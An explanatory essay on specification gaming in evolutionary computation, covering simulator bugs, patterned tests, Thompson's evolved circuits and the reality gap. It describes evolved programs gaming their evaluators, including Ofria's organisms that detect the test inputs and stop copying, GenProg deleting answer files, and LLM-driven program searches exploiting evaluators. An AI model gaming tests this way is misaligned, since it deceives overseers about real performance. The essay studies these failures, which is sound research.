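Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots, using the distance they travelled as fitness. To save computing time, the simulator adjusted its time steps to the number of cells in a robot, with shorter steps for robots with more cells because these were assumed to be less stable. Evolution exploited this shortcut by producing robots with only a few cells, which the simulator moved in long steps. Their lowest cells could sink into the ground between steps, before the simulator detected the collision. The simulator then pushed them out, and the repeated pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor.

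A cell moving down at 10 cm per second sinks up to 0.1 mm into the ground in a time step of one millisecond, and up to 1 mm in a step of ten milliseconds. If the simulated ground pushes back like a spring, the energy of the push grows with the square of the depth, so a step ten times as long can supply a hundred times as much energy. Cheney and colleagues raised the minimum body size, changed how the time step was calculated and increased the damping at the ground.

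Ready-made simulators have similar flaws. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies*, which describes a re-creation of Sims's system on ordinary PCs, warns of deficiencies in off-the-shelf physics engines. In the video game NERO, robot characters evolve while people play. During its development, players put up walls so that the robots would learn to walk around them. The robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that used a little-known bug in the game engine to carry them straight up the walls. After the developers fixed the bug, the robots walked around the walls.

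In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved control software for the brakes that stop aircraft on a carrier. The score favoured low mechanical stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Almost at once, the program found solutions with nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers. They created a force that would have wrecked a real aircraft, but the number was too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero. Rewarding low stress was sensible, but the simulator calculated the stress wrongly.

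### Patterns in the test

A test can have an exploitable pattern even when the scoring rule and the simulated physics are sound. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune were studying why neural networks forget old tasks when they learn new ones. Their simulated agents met a series of objects and received a reward or a punishment for eating them. The objects were randomly reassigned as food or poison in every generation, so agents could not inherit the answer and had to learn it during their lives.

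Some of the high-scoring networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. The objects always alternated between food and poison, starting with food, so an agent could use its most recent reward to choose correctly without identifying any object.

This trick may even have scored higher than real learning. If there are four kinds of food and four kinds of poison, an agent that learns about each kind separately has to guess eight times, once when it first meets each kind, while an agent that relies on the alternation has to guess only once.

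The researchers solved the problem by putting the objects in random order. They did not change the fitness function, which rewarded eating food and punished eating poison, as they intended. The fault was in the order of the objects, although Lehman and colleagues list the case under misspecified fitness functions.

Charles Ofria ran into a similar problem with digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves. He wanted to study how they become robust to harmful mutations, without faster copying complicating the results. His system therefore tested each new mutant in isolation and eliminated it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates in the main population eventually rose anyway. The test always used the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs.

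Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. The organisms still became faster, because some performed the tasks that sped up copying only part of the time. A single short test gives a poor estimate of behaviour that varies at random, so an organism that performed the tasks half the time had a 50% chance of passing. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and eliminating any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

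Physical experiments can have accidental regularities too, as with Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit, which worked only at the temperature of his laboratory.

### Unexpected but valid solutions

Other surprises achieved what the experimenters wanted. Antoine Cully and colleagues used MAP-Elites, which keeps the best design of each kind, to prepare a six-legged robot for damage. They classified gaits by the share of time that each of the six feet touched the ground, and the best gait of each kind was the fastest. If the robot broke a leg, it could search this collection for a gait that still worked and find one in under two minutes.

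The researchers thought it impossible to fill the place in the collection for robots whose feet never touched the ground. Evolution filled it with a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. This gait met the stated conditions and suited the purpose of collecting very different ways to walk, so the test didn't need fixing. The robot began on its feet, but it qualified because the program ignored the first few tenths of a second in order to judge only the steady gait. In Sims's work, ignoring the start of a test instead kept falling creatures out.

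In 1996, David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen evolved neural networks that moved a simulated robot arm to a target point. After they modified the simulator, evolution took five times as long. The modification had accidentally disabled the arm's main motor, so the arm could no longer turn directly towards distant targets. The evolved controllers moved the elbow slowly away from the target and then whipped it back, which turned the whole robot a little. They repeated this until the arm reached the target. Friction presumably held the base still during the slow movement, because the two movements would cancel out if the base could turn freely.

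The simulator had a bug here too, but the solution did not exploit it. The missing motor made the task harder, and the arm still reached the target. The arm's score therefore reflected real success at the task, unlike the scores of the twitching swimmers.

Another robot arm had to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm only to push the box clumsily. MAP-Elites found movements that forced the gripper open by striking the box, after which the gripper held the box firmly. These movements moved the box successfully but defeated the purpose of disabling the gripper. Whether such a solution is valid depends on what the experimenter wanted to learn, and the score did not measure that.

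The purpose also matters in an experiment by Sara Mitri and colleagues on communication between small wheeled robots. The robots scored by finding food and avoiding poison, and each had a blue light the others could see. The researchers expected the robots to stop lighting up near food when they had to compete, but some kept signalling and drove behind the food source, where the others could not see the light. Because the researchers were studying how communication evolves, an unforeseen way to withhold information was a useful result. Watson and Ficici's spinning robots were also a valid surprise, since they did reach the light.

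### Separating a bad score from a flawed world

An experimenter can locate a fault by correcting the suspected flaw in the world or the test, then scoring the same design again with the same fitness function. A twitching swimmer would lose most of its speed under accurate physics, so the fault was in the simulated physics, and the fitness function had stated the aim well enough. Better physics would not lower the score of Sims's falling creatures, because a tall pole falls over in reality too. In their case, the fitness function misstated the aim. The networks that relied on alternation would choose correctly only about half the time if the objects came in random order, so the test was at fault.

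The part of the program that the researcher repaired is a less reliable guide to where the fault lay. Sims dealt with a poor measure of walking by changing the start of the test, and a researcher can respond to almost any flaw in a simulator by adding a penalty to the fitness function, for example for sinking into the ground. Such a penalty may stop one exploit, but the bug remains and can be exploited in other ways. The larger minimum size in Cheney's simulator excluded the robots known to exploit the long time step, while the new time-step calculation addressed the cause.

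When the simulator calculates the fitness, one could equally well attribute an unintended result to a bad fitness function or a flawed simulation. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find arrangements of carbon atoms with very low energy. They used the energy calculated by their model of the forces between atoms as the fitness. Evolution put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected the model, but the next results broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

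An odd feature of a successful design may also come from the mutation rule rather than the fitness function. One of Krcah's swimming creatures had a tiny fin on its back with no obvious function. His mutation rule could never remove a body part. The fin had begun as a large block, and when it got in the way of swimming, mutation and selection shrank it to the smallest allowed size and moved it to where it did least harm. With the same fitness function, a rule that allowed deletion would probably have produced a creature without the fin.

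These repairs also serve as rough experiments. When Sims selected for swimming speed, he got twitching creatures before he corrected the physics and realistic swimmers afterwards, so the fitness function alone did not determine the result. Krcah's change from F₁ to F₂ replaced motionless towers with somersaulting poles, which shows that the scoring rule also had a strong influence. Both comparisons are weaker evidence than a planned experiment with repeated runs. Cheney and colleagues changed three things at once, so the effect of each cannot be determined from their report.

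### Specification gaming

Writers on AI safety use these cases as examples of specification gaming, which *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, 2020) defines as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a list compiled from earlier collections, covers both evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning, and includes only clear hacks, not poor solutions. Lehman and colleagues also make this connection, and suggest that digital evolution could help researchers develop better intuitions about incentives. The definition covers both the falling creatures and the twitching swimmers, so it does not distinguish a badly designed score from a flawed simulator. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives each of its simple test worlds a hidden performance function that measures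 the intended behaviour, alongside the reward that the agent receives. It treats a problem as one of specification if the two differ, and as one of robustness if they do not. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes systems that remain competent in new situations but pursue the wrong goal there, although their reward was correct. The food-and-poison networks also had a sound reward, but they fit this description poorly because they would have had no useful skill left once the order changed.

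Evolutionary search over computer programs has the same problem. Lehman and colleagues describe GenProg, which repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it and scores each version by the tests it passes. One test checked that a sorting program's output was in order, and GenProg made the program return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, a program deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the faulty test then gave it and all its competitors perfect scores. In the program searches of 2025 and 2026, a language model often proposes the changes, but an automatic evaluator still scores the results, and developers have again reported programs that scored well by exploiting weaknesses in the evaluator. The risk should be smallest where the evaluator checks the whole aim exactly, as with a formal proof of a correctly stated theorem, and larger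 where it relies on a sample of tests or a simulation. As with the robots, these isolated reports show that programs can still score well without doing what was intended, but not how often this happens.

### The limits of the collection

The collection cannot support Lehman and colleagues' view that surprises are common, because it does not count uneventful runs. If the 90 submissions to their call were drawn from a pool of 1,000 projects, 9% of the projects produced a story worth submitting, but if the pool was 100,000, only 0.09% did.

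The true number of surprises could also be much higher than the number of submissions, because many researchers never saw the call or had forgotten their own cases. Lehman and colleagues add that papers usually present the final successful experiments as if they were the only ones, so published work also leaves out failed versions of a fitness function. These omissions lower any estimate of how common surprises are, while the selection of striking stories raises it, and there is no way to tell from the collection which effect is larger.

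For the same reason, the stories cannot show which fitness functions are most prone to loopholes. If 20 of the 32 accounts involved a single-term score, for example, that might only reflect how common such scores are in experiments. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to test several fitness functions on each task in a fixed set, and write down a definition of unintended behaviour before running the search.

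Whether a result is surprising depends on the researcher as well as the robot. Someone who knows Sims's work will expect a creature to fall over to gain speed, but a newcomer may be astonished. Lehman and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that experienced researchers develop better intuitions but still get comical results in new simulations. They suggest surveying researchers about how often they are surprised, which would help to estimate a rate but would still rely on self-reports.

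The collection contains only the exploits that people noticed, and many of these had obvious signs. Krcah's scores rose almost tenfold, Feldt's brakes were nearly perfect almost at once, and the food-and-poison networks had hardly any connections. Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to look at their simulated solutions regularly rather than rely on the scores. Looking would expose a robot that vibrates across the floor, but probably not one that walks normally and gains a little false energy at every step.

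## Evolved designs on physical hardware

A simulated robot that gains a little energy from a simulator error at every step will lose that advantage on a real floor. Physical tests can therefore expose errors that are not apparent from the score or from watching the simulation. In the formula s(g) = F(B(D(g), W, T)), moving a finished design out of a simulator or onto another machine changes W, which here covers both the machine and its surroundings. The genotype g and the fitness function F stay the same. If the score changes, the design depended on some condition that differs between the two settings.

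### A circuit that tells two tones apart

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes one of the best-known examples, an electronic circuit evolved without simulation on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA). An FPGA is a chip made of small cells whose functions and connections a computer can change by writing to the chip's memory.

The circuit received a square wave of either 1 kHz or 10 kHz and had to hold its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. The task would be easy with a clock to time the waves, but Thompson provided none. A cell passes on a signal within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the 1 kHz wave lasts a millisecond, and many people thought the task impossible.

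The chip had 64 by 64 cells, of which evolution could use a corner of 10 by 10. The genotype was a string of 1,800 bits, 18 for each cell. Each of the 50 circuits in a generation ran on the real chip for five seconds, hearing ten half-second bursts of the two tones in random order. The run lasted 5,000 generations and took two to three weeks. The fitness function was

F = |k₁I₁ − k₂I₁₀| / 10,

where I₁ is the output voltage added up over the five 1 kHz bursts, I₁₀ is the same for the 10 kHz bursts, and k₁ and k₂ are constants. Thompson chose the constants so that a circuit which merely copied its input to its output would score zero. Without them, such circuits scored slightly more than zero and formed a local maximum that the search could not leave. Earlier experiments had recorded only whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates a digital 0 from a 1, and they failed.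 Thompson's explanation is that the evaluation must reward very small improvements.

The formula has two equal maxima because the score is the same whichever tone gives the high output. The population switched from one maximum to the other during the run. At generation 1,400, the best circuit's output was mostly high for the 1 kHz tone, and by generation 2,800 it was low for that tone. The last visible errors disappeared around generation 4,100.

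To find out which cells the final circuit needed, Thompson held as many cells as he could at a constant output without harming the circuit's behaviour. Only 32 cells had to stay active, and some had no connection through which they could affect the circuit's output. Even so, fixing one of these unconnected cells badly impaired the circuit's performance. Thompson suggests that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. Later tests indicated that they adjusted the delays of nearby signals. Neither a digital simulation of the circuit nor a copy built from separate chips could tell the tones apart.

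The circuit also depended on temperature. It worked perfectly over the range the chip's case had been in during evolution, about 31 °C give or take five degrees. Thompson warmed it to 43 °C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. In both cases, the output for one of the tones occasionally jumped to the wrong value for a moment. The circuit had no time reference except the speed of its own components, which changes with temperature.

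Finally, Thompson loaded the last population into a different corner of the same chip. The previously best circuit lost about 7% of its fitness there, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score. Another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance. When he moved the new population back to the original corner, its best circuit also lost fitness, but another member worked perfectly.

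The fitness function contained no term for temperature or for the exact properties of one patch of silicon, so selection did not penalize circuits that relied on them. The 7% loss suggests that this dependence was limited, and a varied population can contain a replacement. Thompson's tests of the finished circuit show which of these details it needed, but a single run cannot show how often evolved circuits depend on such details. Thompson also claims that the circuit uses much less silicon than a human designer would need, though he concedes that a brilliant designer might prove him wrong.

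### An oscillator that worked as a radio

Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe circuits that relied on conditions outside the chip. Paul Layzell had built a board on which a computer could connect ten transistors in any pattern, using electronic switches. The task was to produce a steady oscillation at 25 kHz without capacitors, the parts that normally set the timing. The fitness function was

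F = a + k(f_min / f_max)(f_target − |f_target − f|),

where a is the strength of the output signal, f is its average frequency over 20 samples, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies in those samples. The last bracket is largest when f equals the target, and the ratio rewards a steady frequency. If f was 60 Hz or less, the score was just a.

Layzell added the term *a* to the fitness function because transistors connected at random hardly ever oscillate. Preliminary experiments had rewarded only oscillation, so the search had no partial successes to select. The new term rewarded any strong signal, even noise. With this term, 10 of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency.

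Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They seem to have amplified radio signals from nearby computers, which were steady enough over the two-millisecond test to earn a good score. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. Layzell had anticipated interference from the 50 Hz mains hum, which the 60 Hz limit excluded, but not from radio. The formula measured the frequency at the output regardless of where the signal came from.

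Some circuits from earlier experiments stopped working when Layzell unplugged the oscilloscope he was measuring them with, because they used it as a path to 0 volts. Several oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They worked again once the computer reloaded them, whether the iron was on or off, but failed if the computer set the switches in a different order. They therefore probably depended on an initial electric charge that disconnecting the iron had removed.

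Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because programmers must decide beforehand which signals can affect a circuit. A physical world therefore offers opportunities that the experimenter never thought of. The creatures that exploited software bugs show that simulators can also contain unplanned interactions, but a design that relies on a bug will lose its advantage outside the simulator.

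### Circuits for more than one chip

As a remedy, Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. In a later experiment, he evolved the final population of the tone circuit further on five chips, each held at extreme conditions. In four of five cases, the circuits became fairly robust.

This method measures fitness in a wider range of conditions, but the experimenter must also decide how to combine the scores. For example, one circuit might score 1.0 on four chips and 0.2 on the fifth, for an average of 0.84, while another scores 0.8 on all five. The first circuit ranks higher if the program uses the average, and the second ranks higher if it uses the worst score. The rule for combining scores is therefore part of the fitness function, even though the formula applied on each chip stays the same.

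Mixtrinsic evolution tests some candidates of each generation in simulation and the rest on hardware. Adrian Stoica and colleagues introduced it because circuits they had evolved on real transistors sometimes failed in a simulator.

Research like Thompson's largely stopped when the manufacturer discontinued his chip, because makers of later chips kept the format of their configuration files secret. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, resumed it on a modern chip after other engineers had worked out the format of its configuration files. They evolved an oscillator with 96 cells and no clock to produce pulses at a set frequency, then loaded it onto three more chips of the same model. It produced no measurable output on two chips and oscillated at about 30 kHz on the third, a completely different frequency from the original.

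Part of this difference comes from the chips. Whitley and colleagues also loaded a simple hand-designed oscillator onto four chips, and its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of about 6%. It oscillated on every chip, while the evolved circuit mostly failed. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two circuits had different structures and frequencies, and the evolved one was unstable even on its original chip, where it missed its target by up to 100 Hz.

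Temperature also affected the evolved oscillator. At 62 °C, its frequency rose by several orders of magnitude before the output fell to zero. After refrigeration at 7 °C, the circuit did not work for several minutes, until the chip warmed up. Whitley and colleagues tested only how well the finished circuit transferred, and unlike Thompson, they did not select for robustness.

Engineers can also evolve a new circuit for each condition. NASA Tech Briefs (2004) describes this approach for space missions, whose electronics may have to work below −220 °C or above 470 °C. An evolved AND gate, a circuit whose output is high only when both inputs are high, worked at 27 °C but stopped working correctly as the engineers heated it to 180 °C, so they evolved another at 180 °C. This approach works if the equipment can run a new search when conditions change.

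### Noise that hides the simulator's details

Testing on real hardware is practical for a chip that can run a candidate in five seconds without wear. Robots are slower and break, so most experimenters evolve them in simulation and then face the reality gap. Circuits evolved in simulation have the same problem. John Koza and colleagues evolved many with a standard circuit simulator but could not build some of them because the simulator allowed unrealistically high currents.

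Nick Jakobi, who worked at the University of Sussex at the same time as Thompson, proposed adding random noise to the simulation. Suppose a simulated proximity sensor always reads 0.62 when a wall is three centimetres away. A controller can evolve to turn at exactly that reading, and it will hit the wall if the real sensor gives 0.55. If the program picks a new value between 0.4 and 0.8 for every trial, such a controller will often fail in simulation too, and selection will favour one that works across the whole range.

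In 1995, Jakobi, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey compared three amounts of noise in a simulation of the Khepera robot. Controllers worked best on the real robot when the simulated noise roughly matched that of its sensors and motors. Those evolved with no noise or with twice the real amount transferred less well, because controllers can also come to rely on excess noise.

Jakobi developed this idea into minimal simulations. The experimenter first lists the few features of the world that the behaviour needs, such as the way a wall affects the sensors, and models only those. Everything else in the simulation can be crude or even wrong, as long as it varies so much between trials that no controller can rely on it. The experimenter also varies the modelled features slightly, because the model will never match reality exactly. Jakobi used these simulations to evolve controllers for a Khepera that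 had to remember a light signal until it reached a junction, a camera robot that distinguished shapes, and an eight-legged walker. All three controllers worked on the physical robots.

Minimal simulations keep the formula for F but replace the single simulated world with a range of them. The experimenter's choice of range still influences which solutions can evolve. If the list of necessary features omits friction, a gait that relies on friction will look unreliable and disappear, even if it would have worked well on the real floor. The method therefore moves some of the designer's assumptions from the fitness function to the simulator, where they are harder to notice.

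### Transfer as a second objective

Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux (2013), in *The Transferability Approach*, start from a different observation. They suspect that the highest scores in simulation often come from behaviour that the simulator models badly, so high fitness and good transfer tend to conflict. Their program therefore selects for both:

1. It evolves controllers in simulation and measures their fitness as usual.
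2. Every so often, it tries out one of them on the physical robot and measures how far the real behaviour differs from the simulated one.
3. From these few tests, it estimates the difference for all the other controllers, on the assumption that controllers which behave alike in simulation will transfer about equally well.
4. It treats a small estimated difference as a second objective alongside fitness.

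The program ranks one controller above another only if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on one, rather than adding the two objectives together. Suppose controller A covers 100 cm in simulation with an estimated difference of 60 cm, B covers 80 cm with a difference of 5 cm, and C covers 50 cm with a difference of 10 cm. B ranks above C because it is better on both objectives. A covers more distance than B but has a larger difference, so neither ranks above the other and both survive. An experimenter who wants a working robot will probably choose B, although A has the highest fitness.

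Koos and colleagues tested the method on a small wheeled robot that had to navigate and on a four-legged robot that had to walk. In both cases, about ten experiments on the physical robot were enough to find controllers that performed and transferred well. They compared the method with several others, including one that added noise as Jakobi did.

Unlike added noise, this method clearly changes what the program selects for. A robot that stands still both in simulation and in reality transfers perfectly, so the new objective does not reward good performance, and the program still needs the original fitness function. But because the new objective depends on how the real robot behaves, the method can protect against errors that the experimenter has not thought of. A minimal simulation can do this only if the experimenter happens to randomise the right feature. The method's weak point is the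 estimate in step 3. If two gaits look the same in simulation but one depends on a badly modelled foot contact, the program may wrongly predict that both will transfer.

### Evolution on the machines themselves

The most direct response is to leave out the simulator, as Floreano and Mondada did with their Khepera robot. The fitness function can stay the same, and every score comes from the real world. The main drawback is that evolution takes longer.

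Evolution on real machines can also include the body. *Environmental Adaptation of Robot Morphology and Control through Real-world Evolution* used a four-legged robot that can change the length of its own legs, so the search could test different bodies without anyone rebuilding the robot. Evolution on two surfaces led to significantly different bodies and controllers. Luzius Brodbeck, Simon Hauser and Fumiya Iida (2015) had a robot arm build and test 500 small walking machines made of cubes, using the results to evolve new designs.

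Thompson's circuit and Layzell's radio both evolved on real hardware, so avoiding a simulator does not guarantee that a design will work elsewhere. It removes the differences between the simulation and the test machine, but the next machine can still differ from the one used for testing. Watson and Ficici's robots probably had less of this problem because their genes had to work on several machines, as did the circuits that Thompson evolved on five chips.

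### Building evolved bodies

In 2000, Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack evolved robot bodies made of bars and motors in simulation, selecting for distance travelled, and then printed them in plastic to test them. After adjusting for size, one of three robots moved about as far as its simulated version. The other two covered less than half the simulated distance because their limbs slipped on the floor. Whether those two kept their simulated behaviour depends on whether the criterion is moving at all or moving as far as predicted.

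In *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms* (2020), Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues built evolved designs from living frog cells. The simulated bodies combined passive skin cells with heart muscle cells, which contract by themselves, and fitness was the distance a body travelled. Before building, the researchers discarded designs that stopped working in simulation when the timing of the contractions varied at random, because they could not control the timing in real tissue. They also discarded shapes that would be too hard to make. Surgically shaped tissue based on the remaining designs moved across the floor of a dish much as the simulation had predicted. A built organism no longer made progress when turned upside down, which suggests that its evolved shape was responsible for the movement.

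Because of the two filters, this is a better test of a design procedure than of evolution alone. The filters work like Jakobi's noise, but they are applied after the search has finished, so they cannot guide it towards robust bodies as noise during evolution can. Because of this filtering, the results for the built organisms also cannot show what share of all the evolved designs would have worked.

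Hardware can also restrict which bodies are possible. The ARE project combined simulated robots with automatically built physical ones, according to the technology news site OODA Loop. It 3D-printed the bodies and fitted them with ready-made "organs" containing the sensors and motors. This allows many body shapes but rules out any body that requires a different kind of motor, however well it might score.

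More recent robots are much more athletic. In 2025, Sam Kriegman's group at Northwestern University described legged robots assembled from identical modules, each a single-jointed leg with its own motor, battery and computer. The group used a search in simulation to find ways of attaching the modules, and the physical robots ran over rough ground outdoors. Because each module works as a robot by itself, the experimenters can get the details of the motor and joint right once and reuse them in every body. This gives the search fewer ways to exploit errors in the simulated parts, but restricts it to bodies made of that one kind of leg.
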